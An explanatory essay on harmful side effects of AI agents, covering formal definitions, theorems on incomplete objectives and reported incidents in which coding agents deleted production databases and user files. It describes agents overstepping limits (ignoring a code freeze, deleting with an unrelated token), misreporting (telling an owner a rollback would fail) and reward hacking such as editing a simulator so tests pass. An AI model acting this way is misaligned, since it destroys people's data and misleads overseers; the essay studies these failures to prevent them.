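# Harmful side effects of AI agents' actions: why they happen, how to prevent them, and whether they show alignment to be hard

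## What counts as a harmful side effect

An AI agent is a system that takes actions over many steps to complete a task, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and buying things. A harmful side effect is damage an agent causes that the task did not require and that the person who set the task would not have approved. Researchers first studied such damage in imagined robots and small simulated worlds. It became a practical problem when companies connected language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, to people's files, mailboxes and databases. The accidents that followed can be blamed on people who gave agents too much access and kept no backups, or taken as evidence that alignment is hard. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do, and does, what its developers and users intend. Both readings depend on which events count as harmful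 side effects, and researchers use different criteria.

Suppose a laptop's disk is nearly full and its owner asks an agent to free some space. The agent lists the largest folders, deletes forty gigabytes of family photographs that nobody has opened for years, and reports that the disk now has room. The report is true, the request was harmless, and nobody attacked the machine. This example is hypothetical, but Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes a similar case, in which an agent told to organise someone's files deletes what it takes to be duplicates and rearranges the folders.

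Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as a system that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs to ask a human. Its behaviour depends on the model, the harness (the software that gives the model its instructions and checks its permissions), the tools, and the environment (the files and systems within its reach). In the laptop case, the model picked the folder, and the tools and environment let that choice take effect.

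Much of the theory describes an agent by its reward function, a rule that scores its states or actions. Training or planning tries to maximise that score. A crude reward function for the laptop would give one point per gigabyte freed. Deleting a gigabyte of photographs would then earn as much as deleting a gigabyte of leftover installation files, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either. Rewards shape a language-model agent during training, but it then usually works from a sentence in English, and "free some space" also leaves out which files to keep.

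### Disruption, lost options and exceeded scope

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and keeping the vase intact earns no reward. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets or walls, and nobody can list everything in advance. The designer should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". A side effect in this sense is a disruption to the surroundings that the task didn't require.

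Amodei and colleagues expect such changes to be bad on average, since people have often already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. They concede that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes, and that the aim is to prevent negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on somebody else. So the disruption definition depends on someone who can tell which changes do harm and which ones the task needed, which is easy enough in the case of a vase.

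Defining harmful side effects by the options they remove is meant to avoid relying on someone's judgment of what is harmful. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test worlds for agents, had already emphasized effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to measure lost options. It compares the actual state of the world with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, and measures how many other states can no longer be reached. If an agent deletes the photographs on a laptop, for example, the owner can no longer print them or send them to a cousin. The measure needs no list of precious objects, and it grows with the size of the loss, so breaking a hundred vases counts for more than breaking one. However,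 it doesn't account for the value of what is lost. In the basic version, which weights all states equally, permanently losing an old log file that nobody would ever have read can count for as much as losing a photograph.

Much recent work on language-model agents uses a definition based on permission instead. The scope of a task is the set of actions and objects that it authorises, explicitly or by reasonable implication. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, write the condition for an operation *op* as follows:

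$$\text{Overeager}(op) \equiv op \notin A \;\wedge\; \left(\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \emptyset \;\vee\; \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \emptyset\right)$$

Here *A* is the set of actions that the user's prompt authorises, and Σ is the state of the environment (files, running processes, network connections and the history of the code). Δ marks what the operation wrote or read, and ∅ is the empty set. *R*<sub>sensitive</sub> is a predefined list of sensitive places, such as stored keys and command histories. In words, an operation is overeager if the prompt did not authorise it and it either changed something or read something on the sensitive list.

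One illustration is a request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, named .env.old, looks like rubbish but holds the only copy of the passwords to a live system. A cautious agent deletes the two rubbish files and asks about the rest, but three of the four coding agents in the illustration deleted the passwords.

The condition doesn't cover an agent that announces a forbidden deletion but never performs it, or one that idly browses folders that are not on the list. It doesn't mention harm, so deleting a worthless file outside the scope meets it just as deleting the passwords does. Nearly all the difficulty is in defining *A*. Qu and colleagues fix the boundary of each test scenario in advance and acknowledge that their method cannot handle tasks whose boundaries nobody can list before the run. Ordinary requests are often like that. OpenAI's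 *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls for an agent to fill in details that its instructions leave open while keeping careful control of its effects on the world, so the scope is always wider than the literal instructions, and someone has to guess by how much.

Researchers who define harmful side effects by permission disagree about whether unauthorised reading counts. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of office assistants, counts only unauthorised writes. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, treat permission as limited to certain data, tools, an objective and a period of work, so reading data outside those limits is also a breach. In their example, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies a contact record that is enough to write it, but the agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Under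 Qu and colleagues' formula, searching the mailbox counts as a harmful side effect only if the mailbox is on the list.

Deleting the photographs is a harmful side effect under all of these definitions if the laptop also held forty gigabytes of real junk. If the photographs were the only large thing on the disk, the definitions would disagree. Deleting them would be the only way to free the space, so the disruption would be necessary in a literal sense, and a definition based on unnecessary disruption would not count it. But the deletion would still remove the same options, and the photographs would still be outside the scope of the request on any sensible reading. The agent should then report that it found nothing safe to delete.

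An agent can also exceed its scope without doing any damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of messages. The deleted messages were advertisements, and Emily lost nothing she wanted. Zhang and colleagues draw on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, to argue that the agent has failed Emily whatever the outcome, because being able to delete a file doesn't give it permission to do so.

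That seems right, and it is a reason to distinguish overeager actions from harmful side effects. An overeager action is one outside the scope of a harmless task, taken without any attacker's influence. Emily's agent took several, but caused no harmful side effect in the sense of damage. Conversely, an agent can cause a harmful side effect while doing a task it was authorised to do. If the laptop's owner asks it to compress the photographs and it picks a setting that ruins them, the owner authorised the compression but not the damage.

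### Neighbouring problems

Reward hacking means earning a high score by a route the designers did not intend. Amodei and colleagues trace both side effects and reward hacking to a badly written objective. Side effects occur when the objective omits something that matters, such as the vase, while reward hacking occurs when the objective has an easy but useless solution. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no mess could switch off its camera. On the laptop, a reward hack would be to alter the program that reports free space and leave the disk as full as it was. A rough way to tell the two apart is to check whether the user got what they asked for. The owner of the photographs did get more free space, so that case counts as a side effect.

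The test is rough because a shortcut can satisfy the request and also do damage. In *VERIHARM-BENCH*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) ask an agent to append one file to another with a script that users can run repeatedly without adding the same lines twice. The agent merges the files correctly but then empties the source file so that a second run has nothing to add. Chen and colleagues call this "harmful success" because the agent completes the task but also causes unintended harm. It resembles a hack, but the merged file is correct, and the user's loss is in a file they never asked the agent to change. Benchmarks also mix side effects with other failures. Qu and colleagues exclude reward hacking and planted instructions from their subject, yet their 24 types of scenario include one for gaming tests and one for obeying planted instructions.

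An agent may also do harm because somebody told it to. The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave, treats harmful instructions from a user or developer separately from errors in carrying out a task, and recommends controlling side effects only to guard against the errors. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will process, such as a web page or an email. For example, a text file in the laptop's download folder might tell any reader to delete the pictures. The owner would lose the same photographs, just as unwillingly, but this time someone wanted them gone. Disruption and lost options can't capture that difference, since both describe only the state of the world, and the formula above doesn't include it either. Cao and colleagues' definition does, because it requires that the breach arise from the agent's own pursuit of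 the goal.

An agent might also seek power as a means, acquiring passwords, money or protection from being switched off because these help with almost any goal. This differs from breaking the vase, which serves no purpose, because the agent takes the step in order to gain control. If the laptop agent gives itself administrator rights so that it can delete any file, it has damaged nothing yet. The closest example from Amodei and colleagues is a robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. They would like it to stay out even if it doesn't intend to spill any. Counting lost options can miss power-seeking, because the agent has gained options. The scope definition covers the laptop agent's change of rights if nobody authorised it.

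Some tasks can't be done without damage. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. Their method subtracts a penalty for lost options from the reward for the task, and the designer scales the penalty so that a good omelette is worth the broken eggs but a few saved seconds are not worth a broken vase. The textbook section *13.10 Social Impact* makes a similar point about a delivery robot, which should not run over cats but may be unable to avoid ants. Such damage is excusable because the user knows about it. A user who says "delete the old videos" has accepted losing the videos, but has hardly accepted losing a wedding film that a relative saved in the same folder last week.

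### Hard cases

| Case | Unneeded disruption | Lost options | Outside the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right intention, wrong files | Yes | Yes, unless a copy exists | Yes |
| Lawful gain that hurts a rival | Doubtful | Yes, but the reward may outweigh it | No |
| Damage by omission | No | No, unless the agent had begun something | No |
| Damage undone an hour later | Yes | No, or slightly | Yes |

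An agent might mean to empty a cache folder but delete photographs instead because of a stray space in the command. All three definitions count this as a harmful side effect, because none of them depends on what the agent meant to do. *Task Success Is Not Enough* includes similar cases, such as an agent that answers a look-alike email from the wrong sender. Amodei and colleagues, however, sort accidents by cause. They reserve "negative side effects" for objectives that leave something out, so an agent with a sound objective and a false belief falls under a different heading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a system that screens a coding agent's actions, likewise separates overeager behaviour from honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. The distinction matters because the two kinds of accident need different fixes. Checking the path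 would have saved the photographs, but it would not have helped in the original example, where the agent deleted exactly the folder it meant to.

**A lawful gain that hurts a rival.** An agent sets prices for a bakery and undercuts the shop across the street, which loses half its customers. Amodei and colleagues want agents to avoid imposing costs on others, and the rival's loss is such a cost, but the disruption was hardly unneeded, because winning customers was the task. The rival certainly has fewer options than if the agent had done nothing. Under the scope definition, the agent caused no harmful side effect, because the owner authorised it to set prices. Most people would judge ordinary competition the same way. But by the same reasoning, an agent whose owner told it to post fake reviews of the rival would also cause no harmful side effect. That is misuse, and a definition based on the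 user's authority does little to protect outsiders from the user.

**Damage by omission.** Suppose an agent notices that a disk is failing but says nothing, and the photographs on it are lost a week later. The agent did nothing, which matches the inaction baseline, so the measured loss is zero. It also performs no operation for the formula to test and disrupts nothing, though one may still think it a bad agent. The result changes once the agent has started something. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that stops moving while it carries a heavy box. The smashed box counts if the baseline is a world in which the robot never began. If the baseline is instead a world in which the robot did nothing at the last step only, letting go is the same as doing nothing, and a penalty has to attribute the damage to the earlier step of lifting the box.

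**Damage undone an hour later.** The agent deletes the photographs, then restores them all from an online backup. How much the disruption matters depends on whether anyone needed the pictures in that hour. On the lost-options view, the result depends on the measure. One that checks only whether a state is still reachable finds no loss, while one that discounts states that take longer to reach finds a small loss. The agent exceeded its scope when it deleted the files, and restoring them doesn't change that. Researchers' tests would also score this case differently. Chen and colleagues check for harm in the final state of the test machine, so an agent that restored a deleted file before finishing would pass. *Task Success Is Not Enough* examines every successful write in the record of the run, so the same agent would fail.

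## Why an incomplete goal leads to damage

The laptop's owner asked for free space and never mentioned photographs. People who ask for help rarely list what should stay as it is, because a human helper takes most of that for granted. An agent that maximises a reward function doesn't, because its score depends only on the features included in the function. Changing anything else doesn't lower the score, so the agent has no reason to avoid changing things the owner didn't mention.

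### The frame problem

AI researchers ran into the problem of unstated assumptions long before they worried about side effects. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program to choose its actions by proving in formal logic that a plan would reach its goal. In one example, a person looks up a number in the phone book and dials it to talk to somebody. The premises were that the caller has a phone book and a telephone, and that the other person has a listed number and is at home. The proof failed because these premises didn't rule out the telephone disappearing, or the other person going out, while the caller was looking up the number. McCarthy and Hayes had to add by hand that after looking up the number, the caller still has a telephone and the other person is still at home.

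With *n* actions and *m* changeable facts, a programmer might have to write *mn* statements saying that an action leaves a fact unchanged. A household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 facts would need up to 100,000, most of them as obvious as "opening the fridge does not change the color of the sofa". *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) defines the frame problem as the problem of avoiding all these statements. One way McCarthy and Hayes suggested to avoid them is to describe an action by what it changes and assume that everything else stays the same.

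Krakovna and colleagues relate side effects to the frame problem, which is about predicting what an action will change. Assuming that anything not mentioned stays the same is a good default for prediction, since most actions leave most things alone. A reward function instead gives no value to anything it omits, so changing those things is as good as leaving them alone. An agent could therefore solve the frame problem completely, predicting where every shard of the vase will land, and still walk into the vase.

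### Why neglected features go to extremes

Indifference explains why an agent fails to protect something, but not why the agent would use it up. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, argued that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, made the stronger claim that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who state their preferences imperfectly.

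This argument holds only if the neglected variable is linked to the goal. Otherwise, the agent has no reason to increase or decrease it. But if the neglected thing uses up a resource that could serve the goal, each unit of it leaves less for the goal, so the agent has a reason to reduce it.

Suppose an agent divides twelve units of storage among project files (*a*), search indexes (*b*) and backups (*c*). The owner's true utility is √*a* + √*b* + √*c*, so each extra unit given to one use adds less than the one before. The goal the owner wrote down is √*a* + √*b*, because nobody thought of the backups.

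| Storage for (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Stated goal | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 4) | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| (5, 5, 2) | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The agent takes space from the backups only because it has already split the other space evenly and has no other way to raise its score. The owner loses 0.11 from the first two units it takes and 0.99 from the last two. An owner who checked halfway would find that the score on the stated goal had risen by 12 per cent and very little had been lost.

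The effect also depends on the starting point. If all twelve units had been in backups, true utility would have started at 3.46, and pursuing the same incomplete goal would have raised it to 4.90. So leaving something out of a goal doesn't always do harm, and Russell was right to say "often".

### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an incomplete goal leads to damage. In its model, the world has *L* attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility *U* rises with each of them. A constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, limits which states *s* of the world are possible. *C* also rises with each attribute, so increasing one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value, *b*. The agent receives a proxy, a stand-in for *U* that depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* smaller than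 *L*. It then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. If the process stopped with some unmentioned attribute above its floor, the agent could still lower it slightly and use the freed room to raise an attribute that the proxy does mention. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have finished. This is why the backups end at zero. They call the result unsurprising and add that the final state may not even be bad.

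The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is as bad as one likes. For every level of utility *u*, take the set of possible states that are at least that good:

$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

Each of these sets has to be compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. If they are all compact, fully optimising any proxy that omits an attribute drives the person's utility to *u* or below, however low *u* is, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is true for any starting state and any method of optimisation. The converse also holds, so without compactness, unlimited loss is not guaranteed.

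Diminishing returns are the natural way to meet the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}\right)^{-1}$$

or how much utility the person gains for each bit of room the attribute takes up. It is enough that sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually shrinks towards zero, that *U* and *C* are each a sum of separate terms for the attributes, and that more of an attribute always takes up at least some minimum of extra room.

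The condition on the floor is easy to overlook, but it affects how much damage the agent can do. In the storage example, backups can't go below zero and having none lowers utility by only a finite amount, so the agent cannot push the owner's utility below 4.90, which is poor but not catastrophic. If the utility were ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c* instead, it would start at 4.16, reach −0.33 when only 0.02 units of backup remained, and keep falling without limit as backup approached zero. The square root suits things the owner could manage without if necessary, while the logarithm suits something more like the only copy of a customer database.

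Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility first rises, then levels off and falls. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), for a total of 16. Moving towards more revenue and engagement can take it through (5, 5, 5, 5), where the total is 20, and on to about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where it is 14.1.

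### What would repair it

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes help within the model. The first is making the agent keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. If the proxy is the person's true utility with those attributes held fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. An agent that started with storage at (2, 6, 4) would even out the files and indexes, raise true utility from 5.86 to 6, and stop. They acknowledge that it is difficult to get the agent to leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed. Impact penalties are an attempt to do that.

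The second change is to let people revise the goal at regular intervals or switch the agent off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because an agent might destroy all the backups for a tiny gain in project files before anyone could react. The only guaranteed strategy is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an "efficient" agent, which reduces one attribute only in order to increase another. The person can then name whichever attributes have the highest sensitivity at that moment, and as long as the changes are small, every gain in the proxy is a real gain.

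For example, if storage starts at (1, 1, 10), a little more space for files is worth about three times as much as the same space for backups. Following the instruction "more files and indexes" then raises true utility from 5.16 to 6 at (4, 4, 4). There, extra space is worth the same for all three, and following the instruction any further lowers true utility. Someone has to notice this and change the instruction in time. The guarantee holds only if the agent changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react and doesn't interfere with their attempts to change its goal. The first condition is a problem for software agents, which can delete a database faster than anyone can read the command.

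Combining the two changes works better than either alone. If the person keeps naming only the most and least sensitive attributes while the agent holds all the others fixed, the process converges on the best possible state. This assumes that utility has diminishing or constant returns and that the constraint is similarly well behaved. It also requires an agent that can leave unnamed attributes alone and a person who keeps watching, both of which are hard to get.

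### Are resources always shared?

The model assumes that more of any good thing leaves less room for the others. This is true of the laptop, where photographs take up disk space that would otherwise be free. It seems false of the vase, because no material passes from the vase to the box the robot is carrying, and a broken vase is no use to the robot.

The premise still holds if time counts as a resource, since the robot loses a few seconds by going around the vase. Effort can count too. Krakovna and colleagues mention an agent that has to remove a computer virus and should avoid deleting files unnecessarily. The task doesn't need the files as a resource, but deleting all of them takes less work than telling infected files from healthy ones.

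This mechanism is weaker than the one in the theorem. Taking care makes the goal harder to achieve, and the goal doesn't reward it. The agent will therefore break whatever is in its path, but it has no reason to look for vases in the next room, or to do damage when avoiding damage takes no extra effort. An agent correcting a spelling mistake gains nothing by deleting a database, so if it does delete one, the cause is probably a false belief or a bad command. Sometimes pursuing the goal even protects things the goal leaves out, as when protecting the data is also the quickest way to make a program work.

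### Does the agent optimise hard enough?

The theorems describe what happens when an agent maximizes its proxy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against reading too much into such results, because whether optimizing a proxy harder leaves people with less of what they really want depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. Most requests to an agent also have a natural stopping point. The laptop's owner might have wanted ten gigabytes of free space, and an agent that found that much in old installation files could stop there.

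*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* makes this point against Russell with a widget factory. An agent that wants as many widgets as possible benefits from taking over the world, but one that wants exactly fifteen might simply build them efficiently and leave everything else alone. The post then gives a reason to doubt even this. Suppose that the agent's score is −(*v* − 15)², where *v* is the number of widgets. Random events affect production, so the expected score is

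$$-\operatorname{Var}(v) - (\mathbb{E}[v]-15)^2$$

Ordinary good work brings the second term to zero. The agent can still reduce the first term, the variance, by making production more certain, and it could do that by building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers or removing people who might interfere. So a target that looks modest can in effect be extreme. But the reply applies only to an agent that keeps working for smaller and smaller gains in certainty. A user who wants free disk space would be happy with an agent that checks the result once and stops.

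Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the strength of optimisation the centre of their argument. They consider goals that score outcomes and ignore how the agent reached them. Under their conditions, a very capable agent with a fixed goal of this kind tends towards catastrophe, while an agent that acts at random is safe. An untrained robot falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Their main theorem bounds how much a safe goal has to say about the designer's real preferences:

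$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\overline V+\overline\sigma/2)\right)$$

The left side is the number of bits of information the agent's goal contains about those preferences. On the right, *p*<sub>att</sub> is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. The other factor measures the gap between the lowest acceptable value, *V*<sup>†</sup>, and the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, which has average *V̄* and spread *σ̄*. The gap widens as acceptable outcomes become rarer.

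Marklund and colleagues seem too quick to conclude that the required information is prohibitive. They reason that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives. But their bound counts only the bits needed to land on some acceptable outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one exactly. With *p*<sub>att</sub> at one in a million, *V*<sup>†</sup> at 0.5 and the arbitrary goal's figure at 0.01, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. It does become prohibitive if acceptable outcomes are astronomically rare, which they may be, since most random sequences of events are junk. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. This fits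 language models poorly, since their main strength is generalising.

They also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. If designers keep an agent close enough to a harmless baseline, some goal containing very little information still beats that baseline. Developers do something like this when they train a language model while keeping it close to its pretrained version. In the storage example, the owner would lose 0.11 instead of 1.10 if the agent stopped at (5, 5, 2).

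One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then edits the simulator to keep the tests passing. An incompetent agent, they argue, would cause minor disruptions at most, because it could hardly get a code change accepted. That holds only where someone reviews the changes. An agent with permission to delete files directly can do serious damage with one short command, which takes little skill. So although the unlimited losses in the theorems require hard optimisation, ordinary accidents can happen without it.

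### What if the agent already knows?

The goals discussed so far have been formulas, but language-model agents work from sentences. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the theory to these agents by treating a prompt as a "lossy projection" of what the user intends. The prompt leaves out unstated requirements, constraints that seemed too obvious to mention, and options that the user had already rejected. On this view, an agent that satisfies the prompt to the letter but violates the user's intention has failed in the same way as a robot with a bad reward function.

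The strongest objection is that a language model has more to go on than its prompt. It has learned about what people value from an enormous amount of text, and if asked whether a laptop's owner would mind losing the family photographs, it will answer correctly. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses a debate about whether researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long warned that giving machines the right goals would be hard, should now think it easier. The evidence that it is easier is that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, seemed to follow directions and stay within moral constraints fairly well. This objection seriously weakens the simplest version of the argument from incomplete goals, because in the theorem an unmentioned attribute has no weight in the agent's choices, while a model that fills in what the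 user left unsaid gives it some.

Researchers at MIRI reply that they always expected capable machines to understand people, and that the hard part is getting this understanding into a machine's goals. Logically, they are right. The storage agent could calculate the owner's loss exactly and still choose (6, 6, 0), because the loss isn't part of what it maximises. But GPT-4 also behaved well to some extent, in addition to giving good answers, so the gap between knowing and acting can't be total. Experiments are needed to measure how wide it is in present agents.

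An agent can also take a preference into account but give it too little weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work and finds conditions under which a goal that lists every attribute can still lead to catastrophe because it gets the trade-offs between them wrong. The result depends heavily on which combinations of attributes are possible. In the storage example, an agent that gives files and indexes ten times the weight of backups leaves 0.06 units of backup, and true utility falls to 5.13 out of a possible 6, not much better than if the goal had left backups out. If the agent gives files and indexes only twice the weight of backups, it leaves 1.33 units of backup, and true utility is 5.77.

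## Deleted data and other accidents in everyday use

Since the middle of 2025, people who use agents for ordinary work have reported losing databases, project files and whole home directories. In some of these accidents, the agent deleted something that was in the way of its task, as the theory of incomplete goals would predict. In others, the deleted data had no bearing on the agent's goal, and a mistaken belief or a badly written command better explains the loss.

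The evidence usually combines machine records, the owner's account and an explanation the agent wrote when the owner asked what had happened. Headlines tend to feature the agent's explanation, which is the weakest evidence of the three.

### Deletions against instructions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose customers build programs by describing them in plain language. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system should change. Fortune reported that the agent still deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data.

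Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from production, the live system that customers use. Replit then began separating development from production automatically and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Until then, the freeze seems to have been only an instruction that nothing enforced.

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026 an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway.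 It used an API token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete volumes. One command took nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane's post, written before the recovery, doesn't mention them.

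Railway received the command, so it can confirm the central facts independently of Crane. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the request carried a valid token with access to the whole account, and that this route deleted volumes at once, whereas a deletion through Railway's website would have waited 48 hours. Crane wrote that every token had full power, but Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower ones, though its website didn't make the choice obvious. Crane later conceded to critics that PocketOS was at fault for leaving a production key on its own computer, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026).

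Crane is the source for what the task was and for the search for a token. The explanation of why the agent thought deletion would help is based mainly on what the agent wrote afterwards. Abdelwahab's post also says the agent decided that deletion was a reasonable step, but Railway's servers could only have recorded the request, so the post can't count as independent evidence of the agent's reasoning.

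### Deletions that went further than planned

In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to refresh a mirror, or second copy, of a project on a Windows machine. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the project's software analysed historical stock-options data, and the job was part of rebuilding a test environment. The most detailed account, in Russian, is Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 directory junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the working project and deleted the files there.

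The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. The developer says 7,332 of them came from the old mirror and the other 48,218 from the live project. The script reportedly ran for 103 seconds, deleting an average of nearly 470 live files a second, too fast for anyone watching to intervene. It also damaged the folder holding the project's version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

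The public knows this log only through the developer's post on Reddit. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* noted that the developer has since deleted the post, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of how much was lost. The technical explanation is still plausible, because deletion scripts are well known to go wrong by following links out of a folder.

Deleting the old mirror was a reasonable part of this job, but deleting the live files did not help complete it. An agent that knew where the junctions led would have had no reason to follow them. At PocketOS, by contrast, nobody had asked the agent to delete any volume, production or staging.

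When William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, it deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and the current syllabus, as Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude recovered the files through the storage service Dropbox. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) dates the loss to 4 November and explains that he could recover the files because Claude couldn't reach Dropbox's version history. Deleting the files didn't help with the renumbering. Claude's apology blamed its "own carelessness", which doesn't show whether a false belief or a bad command caused the deletion.

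Other users describe errors in a single command. *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, a post on Cursor's forum, describes a user who approved a fix and then lost most of the desktop. The agent was trying to remove one leftover folder, but by its own account it misplaced the quotation marks, so the path was split and the command deleted far more. In August 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* in Tom's Hardware.

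Accidents have happened with more than one developer's models. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reported losing about 240 gigabytes of data, including personal folders outside the project, after asking OpenAI's Codex to move some downloaded source code to another drive.

Sometimes a person's setup mistake leads an agent to delete data. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club, used Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems from a written description. According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop meant the software could not distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. The agent then destroyed the network, the services and a database with years of course data. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire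 Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026).

Deleted files can't always be recovered. In the Mythic Society case, which The CyberSec Guru describes, a deletion script ran in the background for four minutes. The agent eventually noticed that files were vanishing and tried to stop it, but during those four minutes the solid-state drive physically erased the freed space. Recovery tools could still list the names of the files, but their contents had become zeros.

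Owners can also blame the wrong program. One developer publicly accused Claude Code of wiping uncommitted work every few minutes, then discovered that the cause was a tool the developer had built and left running. The evidence in the PocketOS case is stronger than in most because a second company, which had its own records and little reason to please the customer, confirmed the deletion.

### What a confession is worth

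When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. This shows that the model could recognize the conflict once Crane had pointed out the deletion, but not that it had considered the rule before sending the command. The reply therefore doesn't support PC Gamer's conclusion that the AI knowingly broke its guidelines.

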